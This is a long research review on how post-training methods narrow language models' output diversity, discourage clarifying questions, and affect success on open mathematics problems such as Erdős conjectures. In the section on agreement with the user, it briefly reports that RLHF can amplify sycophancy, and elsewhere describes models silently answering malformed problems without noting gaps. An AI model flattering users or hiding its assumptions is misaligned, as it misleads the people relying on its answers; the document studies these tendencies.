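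Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most √KL(*p* ‖ *q*), where *p* is the distribution of people's answers and *q* is the model's. Whether two answers match depends only on the pair, so the gap can't exceed the difference between the distributions of pairs. Pinsker's inequality limits that difference to the square root of half their KL divergence. Since pairs have twice the divergence of single answers, the half cancels. SFT with enough data lowers this divergence, so it has to bring the model's variety closer to that of the people it imitates.

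The experiments support this. Three of four small, instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models started with median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9 on three large opinion surveys. After fine-tuning on enough real responses, all four had ratios close to 1. On programming problems, the models' ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved toward 1 from both sides.

This makes the recovery in Instruct less surprising and supports the view that Think narrowed because of what it imitated. The surveys are an unusually favourable case, though, since they contain many people's answers to the same question. Example answers with one polished reply per prompt give a model much less information about which other replies would be acceptable. Skobelev and colleagues note that more data doesn't remove the narrowing from preference tuning, because the target of that tuning is itself narrow.

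### Keeping the base model's range of topics

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found that more fine-tuning examples made stories less varied. This result and the seemingly contradictory one from Skobelev and colleagues fit the same explanation. As a model learns its examples more thoroughly, its output moves closer to their level of variety, so training on survey responses makes the output more varied and training on a narrow set of instructions makes it less varied.

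Springer and colleagues had models continue "Once upon a time" and used another model to label features of each story, such as its location and genre. Larger Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 base models told more varied stories than smaller ones, but the reverse was true of the released instruction-tuned versions. They attribute this to SFT, but the developers of those released models also used preference tuning, so this comparison can't separate their effects. The effect of adding examples is better evidence because it comes from the researchers' own fine-tuning.

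Their remedy separates what a reply is about from how the model writes it. During text prediction, each document begins with a short annotation that lists features such as its topic, subject area and main characters. The fine-tuning examples carry annotations too, but the model is not penalised for predicting them wrongly, so it learns how to write a good reply about a given topic without learning which topics the examples favour. In use, the model first generates an annotation and then a reply that matches it.

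On the story task, this method closed about 85% of the gap in variety between a standard fine-tuned model and the base model, at 2.5 billion parameters. But a developer has to annotate the text before the first stage of training, so the method can't fix an existing model. It also preserves the base model's tendencies along with its variety. If ordinary text nearly always discusses short trips in terms of distance, the annotations will probably do the same, and the model will still suggest walking and leaving the car at home.

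### When a model can no longer take the other side

A repetitive model may still give a different answer when asked. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) studied whether training can also remove this ability. They used SFT, DPO or RLHF to train models to choose the same side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism, in every response to a set of everyday dilemmas. Each dilemma had two reasonable options, one for each side.

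Models trained with SFT soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. Dierking and colleagues call this *default collapse*. With further training, models also became worse at choosing the other side when the prompt explicitly told them to. A weaker KL penalty increased this decline in both DPO and RLHF.

The models could have been refusing to switch sides, or they could have lost track of which option belonged to which side. To find out which, the researchers asked the models which option expressed a given value, without asking them to adopt that value. On the questions where the models couldn't switch sides, they usually got this wrong too.

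The knowledge remained, however. Llama 3.1 had fallen to almost zero on both tests, but a small amount of fine-tuning on the recognition questions alone raised both scores above 90%, while the model mostly kept its trained preference. The two kinds of prompt had similar wording, which may explain part of the recovery. Some models that no longer picked the other option could still argue for it in their own words, at least until they were trained further.

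This result is more serious than repetition because asking for the alternative stopped working. It is also an extreme case, since the main runs rewarded one side on every question, while ordinary post-training mixes many goals and seldom punishes one view so consistently. Both options were reasonable, so the experiment can't show that the same thing happens to a correct answer when raters prefer a wrong one.

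Dierking and colleagues propose a remedy in which the developer sets a target for how often each view should appear, and training pays a penalty for departing from it. In the best solution, the share of each view is proportional to

(share under ordinary RLHF)^(1 − *w*) × (target share)^*w*,

where *w* runs from 0 to 1 and grows with the penalty. If ordinary RLHF would give two views 99% and 1%, the target is an even split and *w* is 0.5, the shares become about 91% and 9%. Which replies the model prefers within each view stays the same.

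In a preliminary test, a model learned to favour the rewarded side of one value while its views on another moved closer to the target. The developer must list the views in advance, which is possible for a known disagreement but not for a constraint nobody has noticed.

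## Whether raters reward answering the first reading of a question

Even raters with no preference for familiar text could push a model toward the familiar answer by preferring replies that answer a question over replies that ask what the user means. The mathematician Igor Rivin makes this argument in *Frontier LLMs Refuse Too Little, or RLHF Considered Harmful*, an essay about malformed mathematics problems. One problem gives the equation d*Y*/d*z* = *AY*, then the word "where" and a large matrix. The matrix is probably *A*, but the problem doesn't say so. According to Rivin, models fill in what the author presumably meant and solve that problem without mentioning the gap.

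Spelled out, the hypothesis makes four claims:

1. Raters judge a single reply without seeing how the conversation continues.
2. They prefer a reply that answers to one that asks for clarification.
3. The reward model learns this preference.
4. The trained model stops looking for other readings and answers the first one.

Rivin offers no rating data, and one of his tests counts against the last claim. He had nine models check a problem about "stable pairs", a term with at least three competing definitions. Eight listed the defects and asked for clarification. The ninth, running at its highest reasoning effort, called the problem well posed and solved it. Rivin suspects that longer reasoning makes models fill gaps more readily, but this is one model's reply to one problem. The other eight show that fully trained assistants can still find other readings when asked to check the question.

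Rivin also ran nearly 200 problems from a commercial benchmark through an automatic checker, which flagged more than half as not well posed, though some of these may be false alarms. The models that had tried to solve the problems never asked for clarification, but a model taking a benchmark usually has nobody to ask. Rivin, who offers a free tool called Polya for such checks, describes his numbers as preliminary.

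### What raters see and what they prefer

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, propose the same explanation for everyday questions. In their example, GPT-4 and Gemini each assume one meaning of the word "football". In standard practice, raters do judge single replies. They read the conversation so far and rank candidates for the next reply, so they can't see whether a clarifying question would have led to a better answer. The researchers acknowledge that they are speculating when they say raters then favour answers that presume one meaning.

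*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. Questions appeared in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones. Since each pair has one preferred and one rejected reply, a reply with a question was the preferred one about 43% of the time.

Training can amplify even this mild dislike of clarifying questions. Suppose 57% of raters prefer an answer and 43% prefer a clarifying question, and the model was equally likely to give either before training. Under the formula that Slocum and colleagues use for disagreement among raters, training with β = 0.1 would make the answer about 17 times as likely as the question, so the model would ask about 6% of the time.

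The real split between answers and clarifying questions could be quite different, because the search counted every question, including offers of more detail at the end of a full answer. UltraFeedback's judgments are also synthetic, so they aren't direct evidence of what human raters prefer.

People don't seem to mind clarifying questions when they see the whole exchange. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Half got a recommendation immediately, and the other half first answered two questions about their preferences. Those who answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood.

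Participants' satisfaction was a poor indicator of whether the recommendation was right. Two of the three recommendations that each person saw broke a stated requirement. For example, someone might need a lock installed within a week, and the assistant would recommend one that takes two weeks to arrive. Participants accepted 52% of the flawed recommendations when the assistant had asked questions and 39% when it hadn't. They also spent less time reviewing recommendations when it had asked questions, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81.

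Some of the extra acceptance may be reasonable, since the questions let the assistant match people's preferences. But among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a flawed recommendation when the flaw was in a part of the plan the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. Both kinds of recommendation followed every preference the person had given, so a better match can't explain this difference. Raters who judge whole conversations might therefore reward questions that make them feel understood, even when the final answer is wrong.

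### Judging the answer that follows a question

Zhang, Knox and Choi tested training that takes the later answer into account. They taught three small base models to ask clarifying questions about factual queries, then used DPO to improve the questions. One version learned from Starling, a reward model trained on 3.8 million judgments of single replies. Another learned from simulated users who each wanted a particular answer and responded to the model's question. This version favoured questions that led to those answers.

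The scores below are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 100. A model scores higher when it gives more of the answers users expected and fewer wrong ones.

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Asks first, SFT only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Asks first, trained on single-reply judgments | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Asks first, trained on later answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

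Training on later answers worked better than training on judgments of single replies in all three models. Starling only ranked clarifying questions against each other, so the result suggests it is bad at choosing a useful question but can't show that it ranks answers above clarifying questions.

The gain may also have little to do with ambiguity. Training on later answers raised scores over SFT by 5.0 to 6.6 points on ambiguous questions, and by 5.0 to 7.3 points on questions with only one accepted answer, where there should be nothing to clarify. The researchers conclude that clarifying questions help models recall answers in general. Hints from the simulated users could produce the same pattern, because those users knew the answer they were supposed to want. The researchers discarded user responses that contained the answer, but a response can give a hint without stating it. Real users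 who don't know the answer can't give such hints.

A further experiment is more relevant to the hypothesis because the models could choose between asking and answering. Llama 2 asked a question 12% of the time before preference tuning and 56% of the time after DPO based on later answers, even though ties counted in favour of answering directly. The share rose from 40% to 57% for Llama 3 and from 43% to 61% for Gemma. So preference tuning doesn't inherently discourage questions, and its effect depends on what the raters judge.

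Llama 2 did not become much better at choosing when to ask for clarification. Its choices matched people's labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% if it had asked equally often but at random.

### What preference tuning did to questions

To see the effect of ordinary preference tuning, Shaikh and colleagues had models write the supporter's next message in emotional support conversations between people. They then used GPT-4 to check these messages for three ways of establishing mutual understanding: clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I see".

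One study trained Mistral 7B with SFT and then with DPO on UltraFeedback, testing ten versions from each stage. More SFT had no clear effect on how well the model's choices matched those of human supporters at the same points in the conversation. More DPO reduced the match in all three comparisons, with correlations between the amount of DPO and the match ranging from −0.70 to −0.89.

Shaikh and colleagues conclude that preference tuning makes models assume they have understood instead of checking. But a model could match human behavior less closely without asking questions less often.

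| Share of messages | Human supporters | Mistral after SFT | Mistral after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Follow-up questions | 27.9% | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| Acknowledgements | 12.9% | 12.1% | 19.1% |

Clarifying questions did not become rarer after DPO, but they were too rare both before and after it to show a trend. Follow-up questions became less common, though the drop could just about be due to chance. The three combined became more common, which contradicts the paper's statement that they declined regardless of model or method.

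Llama 7B models trained on three datasets of human feedback provide the best evidence here that tuning on human preferences changes how a model checks its understanding. Their match with human supporters fell by 39% after training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, and by 42.5% after DPO. The three behaviours also became 7% less frequent after PPO and 12% less frequent after DPO. But the figures mix questions with acknowledgements, and nobody measured whether the models then gave more wrong answers.

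Models could also learn to answer immediately by imitating their training examples. In UltraChat, the dataset for Mistral's supervised fine-tuning stage, the assistant asked a question in only 11.8% of the examples.

Instructions can make a model ask more questions, but not necessarily at the right time. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask questions where necessary, follow-up questions rose from 11% to 42% of its messages, well above the human rate. Clarifying questions rose from zero to 1.2%, but the model and human supporters agreed on when to ask them slightly less often than chance would predict.

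Recent papers disagree about how often current assistants ask clarifying questions. *Is That Clear?* says they increasingly do, while *Let Me Clarify* (2026) says such questions are scarce in practice. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) tests whether models ask at the right time, by rewarding them for finding the user's intended meaning and penalising unnecessary turns. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, followed by GPT-4.1, which has no extended reasoning. K2-Think V2, a reasoning model, often found the intended meaning but scored far below zero because it took too many turns. The hypothesis that raters reward answering the first reading predicts too few questions, so it doesn't explain K2-Think V2's extra turns.

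Training can also make a model's questions more useful. *Asking What Matters* (2026) rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for asking about information that affects a software task and that the user can realistically provide. The model matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions.

### Combining ratings from people who mean different things

Even when each rater judges sensibly, their combined votes can favour the most common reading of a question. Suppose ten people ask the same question about football, six meaning American football and four meaning soccer. Each person prefers an answer about their own sport to a clarifying question, and a clarifying question to an answer about the other sport. The answer about American football then beats both the clarifying question and the soccer answer by six votes to four, even though a clarifying question could have led to the right answer for all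 ten people.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a similar loss in *Hidden Consensus*. Twenty Malaysians rated replies to 107 prompts about local issues. Each prompt had three replies, and three people judged whether each reply was acceptable. For 79% of the prompts, a majority approved at least two replies, so choosing a single winner would discard an acceptable reply. The paper illustrates how two answers can both be valid with the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

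The finding that 79% of prompts had two or more majority-approved replies is weaker evidence than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of the replies overall, and accepting that share at random would have produced a figure of about 80%. Their written reasons are better evidence that some replies reflected different but sensible views. Chua and colleagues also didn't train a reward model, which could have given two acceptable replies nearly equal scores.

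Some disagreement between raters may not be worth preserving. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that raters may understand "helpful" as informative, supportive or easy to act on, and that some may answer without a settled opinion. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from a dataset, the majority judgment about harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who wants to keep alternative readings therefore has to find out why raters disagreed, which a simple vote doesn't reveal.

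### Early assumptions that persist

Choosing the wrong reading would matter less if models corrected themselves as the user explained more. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested this with 15 models by splitting complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one at a time. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so the correct answer is five hours, but a model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three.

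When models received an instruction in pieces over several messages, their performance across six tasks was 39% lower on average than when they received the complete instruction at once. When they got all the pieces in one message, they kept 95% of their original performance, so rewording the instructions explains little of the loss.

On programming and mathematics problems, models averaged 31 points out of 100 when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64 when they waited until the last fifth. Answering early may not cause the lower scores, because the problems models answer early might differ from those they wait to answer.

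Another test gives better evidence that the earlier conversation hurts performance. GPT-4o scored 77 when the simulated user repeated all the information at the end, and 91 when the model got the same pieces in a single message with no conversation before it. The final message contained everything the model needed, so something earlier in the conversation must have lowered the score.

The model's own first attempts are a likely cause. On several tasks, later attempts grew longer, and the last ones were 20% to 300% longer than answers to complete instructions, as one would expect if models kept adding to an old solution instead of starting again. This resembles the Einstellung effect, with the interfering method coming from the model's earlier reply.

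*Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.1 8B to hold back its answer raised accuracy in such conversations from 44.7% to 71.7%. The training also targeted the final answer, so waiting may not account for the whole gain.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They attribute models' failures in multi-turn conversations to a gap between what users intend and how models interpret it, not to a lack of ability. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) finds that frontier models can treat something the user mentioned earlier as still applying when it no longer does.

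Laban and Hayashi tested only fully trained assistants, so their results can't show whether preference tuning made the models answer early. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models, did about as badly as models without extended reasoning.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user's stated view, can lead to the same wrong answer for a different reason. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites evidence that some forms of sycophancy get stronger after RLHF, possibly because raters favour replies that agree with their views.

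Suppose a user writes that the car wash is only 50 metres away, so they plan to walk. A model might agree because the distance is short or because the user has already decided. An experimenter could test which by changing the message so that the user plans to drive. A sycophantic model should then recommend driving, while a model that relies on the distance should still recommend walking. The original car wash question includes no opinion from the user, so sycophancy is an unlikely explanation for the mistake there.

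### When the usual reading is the right choice

Answering the usual reading is often the best policy. Let *q* be the share of users who mean the usual thing, *L* the cost of answering the wrong reading and *c* the cost of answering a clarifying question. Asking is worthwhile only if

(1 − *q*)*L* > *c*.

Suppose a wrong answer wastes two minutes and a clarifying question takes ten seconds to answer. If 2% of users mean something unusual, answering immediately wastes 2.4 seconds on average, so the model shouldn't ask. If 40% do, it wastes 48 seconds, and asking is better. When a wrong answer could be dangerous or expensive, asking can be better even if few users mean something unusual.

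People seldom ask for clarification either. In Shaikh and colleagues' data, clarifying questions made up about 3% of the human supporters' messages and 4% of the language teachers'.

*What Is a Clarification?* (2026) tests a prompt that tells the model to ask a clarifying question only if at least two plausible readings lead to different answers that it can reliably give. This rule avoids questions about ambiguities that don't affect the answer, but a model can't follow it without considering the second reading. When one reading is much more likely, the model can also answer that one and state its assumption, which takes the user a few seconds to read.

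The car wash question doesn't need clarification, and a rater who prefers direct answers over clarifying questions could still choose the reply that recommends driving. Studies of clarifying questions are therefore only indirect evidence of how raters judge replies to questions with hidden constraints. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why a model decided that the infertile rabbits must be only temporarily infertile, since it had considered the right reading and rejected it.

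### An experiment that could decide the matter

The most direct test would compare a base model with its preference-tuned version on trick or insight questions. A search of papers from 2025 onwards found no such comparison, though one may exist. Fascendini and colleagues tested their altered riddles only on released assistants. The nearest result is Olmo 3's decline on TruthfulQA, though strict marking may explain the decline.

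The question format could also distort a comparison of base and instruction-tuned models. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 open models of both kinds on stories in which a character may hold a false belief. It used the same text-completion format for all of them, which could put the tuned models at a disadvantage, so it retested 21 tuned models in their own chat format. An experiment on trick questions should likewise use both formats.

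To isolate the effect of the ratings, researchers could make three copies of one model after SFT:

- The first copy would learn from human judgments of single replies.
- The second would learn from judgments of the same replies by raters who also see what happened next, including whether the advice worked.
- The third would get the same amount of additional SFT and no preference tuning.

The replies should include an answer to the common reading, an answer to the less common one, a clarifying question, and an answer that states its assumption. The ratings would then show directly whether people prefer an answer over a clarifying question, before any model is trained on them.

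The test questions should be new and come in pairs, such as everyday scenarios with and without a hidden constraint, and riddles with and without a trick, so that a model can't appear to improve just by treating every question as a trick. Researchers should sample many answers to each question and separately ask the model to list the possible readings. If it can list the right reading but doesn't use it when answering, training has changed what it does by default without removing its ability to find other readings.

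If the hypothesis is right, selectivity should fall in the copy trained on single replies but not in the other two. A fall in both preference-tuned copies would suggest a shared cause, such as typicality bias or the training objective. If the base model already ignores the constraints and none of the copies does worse, the mistake more likely comes from text prediction.

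## Checkable rewards and open mathematics problems

In 2025, researchers at Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) tends to narrow a model's search for solutions. RLVR could instead have widened the search, because it replaces human raters, who may teach a model to prefer familiar answers, with a program. The program gives a correct solution the same reward whether its method is standard or unusual.

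### One attempt or hundreds

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR by pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. For mathematics, they used base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and versions of them that other developers had trained with RLVR.

The trained models solved more problems than the base models with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every mathematics test. On the Minerva problem set, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. Results were similar on programming tasks and mathematics problems with pictures, although the starting models there had usually already had some post-training.

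Yue and colleagues also ran RLVR themselves on 2,000 mathematics problems. Pass@1 on those problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 kept falling. On Minerva, training increased both the number of problems a model solved nearly every time and the number it never solved, while fewer problems were solved only occasionally.

### How an average can rise while problems drop out

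Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves problem A in 30% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, the model solves A in 90% of its attempts and never solves B.

| Chance of at least one correct answer | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, problem A | 30% | 97% | 100% |
| Base model, problem B | 2% | 18% | 99% |
| **Base model, average** | 16% | 58% | nearly 100% |
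| Trained model, problem A | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Trained model, problem B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Trained model, average** | 45% | 50% | 50% |

Training has nearly tripled the average for a single attempt, but the model can no longer solve B.

The reward itself doesn't favour this loss, since correct answers to A and B receive the same reward. Under the formula that GX-Chen and colleagues use, with β = 0.1, a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 22,000, which would raise the success rate on B from 2% to 99.8%. If a model stops solving B after RLVR, it must be because real training falls short of the optimum. In preference tuning, by contrast, the optimum itself can favour a wrong answer if most raters do.

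One reason is that training samples only a few attempts at each problem. In their own training runs, Yue and colleagues generated eight per round. If the model's success rate on a problem is 2%, all eight attempts fail in 85% of rounds, leaving no correct attempt to reinforce. Problem A yields at least one correct attempt in 94% of rounds, so the model learns mostly from A.

What the model learns from A can then affect how it approaches B, because the same model attempts both problems. If A's usual method fails on B, making that method more likely everywhere could make the model less likely to try the one B needs. This would resemble Luchins's water jar experiments, where practice with one formula led people to miss another. Yue and colleagues didn't test whether methods displace each other like this, so it is only a possible explanation.

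They did test some remedies:

- Generating 32 attempts per problem instead of eight improved pass@k slightly. In the example, this would raise the chance of seeing a correct answer to B from 15% to 48%.
- A weak penalty for drifting from the starting model left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much worse, although such a penalty should help preserve rare solutions.
- Raising the temperature until the trained model's output was as random as the base model's recovered only part of the loss.

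The base models still did better at large *k*. The temperature result also suggests that reduced variety explains some, but not all, of the missing solutions.

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR brings out reasoning the base model already had and adds nothing fundamentally new. Their evidence that the base model already had this reasoning is good on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, where the trained model solved almost no problem that its base model couldn't. They also found that base models assign high probability to the trained models' solutions, but checked this on only two problems.

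A small model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts. So SFT can widen the range of problems a model can solve if the examples contain methods it lacked.

### Was the training too limited?

RLVR may need longer training to find new methods. The best-known attempt to show this is ProRL, a 2025 Nvidia project that trained a model for much longer than usual. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for longer could overtake its base model. Pass@256 fell as their training continued, which is a reason to doubt that extra rounds on the same 2,000 problems would help, but it is weaker evidence about training on a larger and more varied set.

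*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a reason why more standard RLVR training may not be enough. The problems that most need a new method are the ones on which every attempt fails, so the model learns nothing from them under standard RLVR. The paper proposes a curriculum, which generally means ordering the training problems so that easier ones prepare the model for harder ones. For example, if the model first practised on an easier problem that needs B's method, it might start to solve B often enough for training to reinforce that method.

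The paper also sets out a fair test of whether training has extended what a model can do. If it has, the trained model should solve problems that the base model couldn't, given the same large number of attempts.

The finished Olmo 3 models did about as well as their base model or better on most tasks when given 16 attempts, so a loss is not inevitable. But those models had also been through SFT and DPO, and 16 attempts may be too few for the base model to catch up.

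### Right answers from bad reasoning

The other main objection is that pass@k overstates what base models can do, because an answer can be right by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. By that measure, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did better after RLVR at every number of attempts tested, up to 1,024.

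Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read some of the solutions themselves. They chose problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, where luck is most likely to matter. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model produced at least one properly reasoned solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the AIME, the base model did so for 5 of 6 problems and the trained model for 4 of 6.

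So luck doesn't explain most of the base models' rare successes on school mathematics. Six AIME problems are too few to show whether this also holds for harder problems. Both papers tested a model trained with a method called DAPO. The base model outscored it when only answers counted but scored lower when reasoning counted too, which suggests that lucky answers do affect scores on at least some tests.

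Luck probably doesn't explain the programming results, because a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a guess. RLVR makes a model more likely to be right on the first attempt, but it can also stop the model from producing some rare solutions. Researchers still disagree about how often this happens on hard mathematics.

### Sixty-eight open problems

All of these tests use problems that people have already solved. Open problems are a better test of whether models can get past familiar approaches, because experts have usually tried those approaches without success.

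The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is a test made up of 68 of the open ones. Bloom chose them from 652 candidates, taking only problems for which a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the kernel has several versions written in different languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to affect the others.

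Five models got one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets and different settings brought Astra's total to five.

| Problem | What it asks | Astra's result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
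| 1 | How large must the numbers in a set be if all its subsets have different sums? | Disproved the conjecture | 2 of 4 |
| 74 | Can a network that is almost two-colourable need infinitely many colours? | Disproved the conjecture | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | How many primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set? | Proved the conjecture | 4 of 4 |
| 548 | How many links force a network to contain every tree of a given size? | Proved the conjecture | 1 of 3 |
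| 571 | How fast can the number of links grow in networks that avoid a given pattern? | Proved the conjecture | 1 of 3 |

These attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. Most of the 63 unsolved problems had between two and five attempts. After three failures in a row, the true chance of success on one attempt could still be as high as about 63%, so these failures are weak evidence of what Astra could eventually solve.

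Problem 1 dates from 1931. Every subset of {1, 2, 4, 8} has a different sum, and so does every subset of {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set of *n* numbers is at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier construction had brought the fraction down to 0.22, and Astra showed that it can be as small as one likes.

The format may have helped, because it allows for a disproof as readily as a proof, while a mathematician who trusts Erdős might look only for a proof. The MAA (Mathematical Association of America) published a similar explanation of an earlier success, OpenAI's disproof in May 2026 of Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. According to the MAA, the model used ideas that mathematicians had already explored, and its contribution was to assume Erdős was wrong and keep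 applying known approaches until one worked.

Astra's repeated solutions are also relevant to diversity collapse. On a first reading, Adamczewski and Bloom think its six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and its four proofs of problem 126 also contain three. So a fully trained model can use different methods on the same problem, at least in long attempts at a hard one.

The number of solved problems then rose quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) web page lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, counting solutions by anyone, with or without AI. Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. The 17 of 68 can't be read as a success rate, because the solutions come from different solvers with different budgets and an unknown number of failed attempts.

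On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are spread out. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof.

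But Claude didn't choose the approach by itself. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. He says he found a substitute for the step that fails for whole numbers, and he credits Claude with the crucial steps near the end. The proof is 17 million lines of code, and Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* notes that no conventional, readable version exists yet. Until mathematicians understand the argument, they can't say how much of it is new.

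None of these results shows which stage of training made the solutions possible. Adamczewski and Bloom tested only released or nearly released models, with no base model for comparison.

### The usual first move on problem 1196

Mathematicians have given a much fuller explanation of GPT-5.4 Pro's solution to Erdős problem 1196. That problem isn't among the 68 because the model solved it in April 2026, before Bloom made his selection.

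A set of whole numbers is *primitive* if no number in it divides another, as in {4, 6, 9}. Erdős gave each primitive set a score, the sum of 1/(*n* log *n*) over its members *n*. In 1966, he and two colleagues conjectured that the upper limit on a primitive set's score approaches 1 as the set's smallest number grows. Jared Duker Lichtman proved the best earlier bound, about 1.40.

*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) explains both the old approach and the new one in terms of chains of divisors. For instance, dividing 12 by 3, then by 2, then by 2 again gives the chain 12, 4, 2, 1. Each number in the chain divides all the earlier ones, so a primitive set can contain at most one of them.

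Now suppose the chain is random. It can meet the set at most once, so the probabilities that it passes through each member add up to at most 1. If the chain passed through each large *n* with probability 1/(*n* log *n*), these probabilities would add up to the set's score, so the score could not exceed 1. The task is to find a rule for dividing that gives probabilities close to these.

Much of the earlier work since Erdős's 1935 paper in effect used the rule of always dividing by the largest prime factor. With this rule, the chance of passing through *n* can be as low as about 56% of 1/(*n* log *n*). That proves only that the score is at most 1/0.56, or about 1.78, and lowering the bound to 1.40 took further ideas.

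GPT-5.4 Pro's approach leads to a rule that picks the divisor at random. The chain can divide *n* by any power of a prime *p* that divides *n*, each with probability log *p* / log *n*. For 12, the possible divisors are 2, 4 and 3. Their probabilities add up to 1 because log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12.

| Next number after 12 | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (divide by 3) | 100% | 44% |
| 6 (divide by 2) | 0% | 28% |
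| 3 (divide by 4) | 0% | 28% |

In one version of the proof, the chain runs in reverse, from 1 upwards. It then passes through a large *n* with probability very close to 1/(*n* log *n*), and the conjecture follows.

Alexeev and colleagues also explain why the old rule was a poor starting point. The argument based on it works equally well for a broader class of sets, whose scores can get close to 1.78. Any proof that reaches 1 must therefore use a property that only primitive sets have.

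In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao says that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard moves. He says they "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one", as if they had a mental block. This looks like the Einstellung effect in experts. The model that solved the problem had presumably trained on some of the earlier papers, but it didn't follow them.

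The formula behind the probabilities was well known in related parts of mathematics, and the new step was to apply it to this question. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* reports that Tao nevertheless thinks the link the formula creates between the divisors of whole numbers and random processes could matter well beyond this problem.

A long search with a checker doesn't explain this success. Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, sent the model a single prompt, and the model reportedly found the solution in about 80 minutes. The check in Lean came later. Price didn't know the problem's history, so he is unlikely to have steered the model away from the usual approach.

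People still had to recognize the answer's value. Lichtman described the raw proof as poor and said that it took an expert to work out what it meant. Price also gave the model other Erdős problems from time to time, so this success should be weighed against an unknown number of failures.

### What an automatic checker can catch

A checker makes repeated attempts much more useful. If three of a model's 300 attempts at a theorem are valid proofs, Lean will find them. Without a checker, someone would have to read all 300 plausible arguments.

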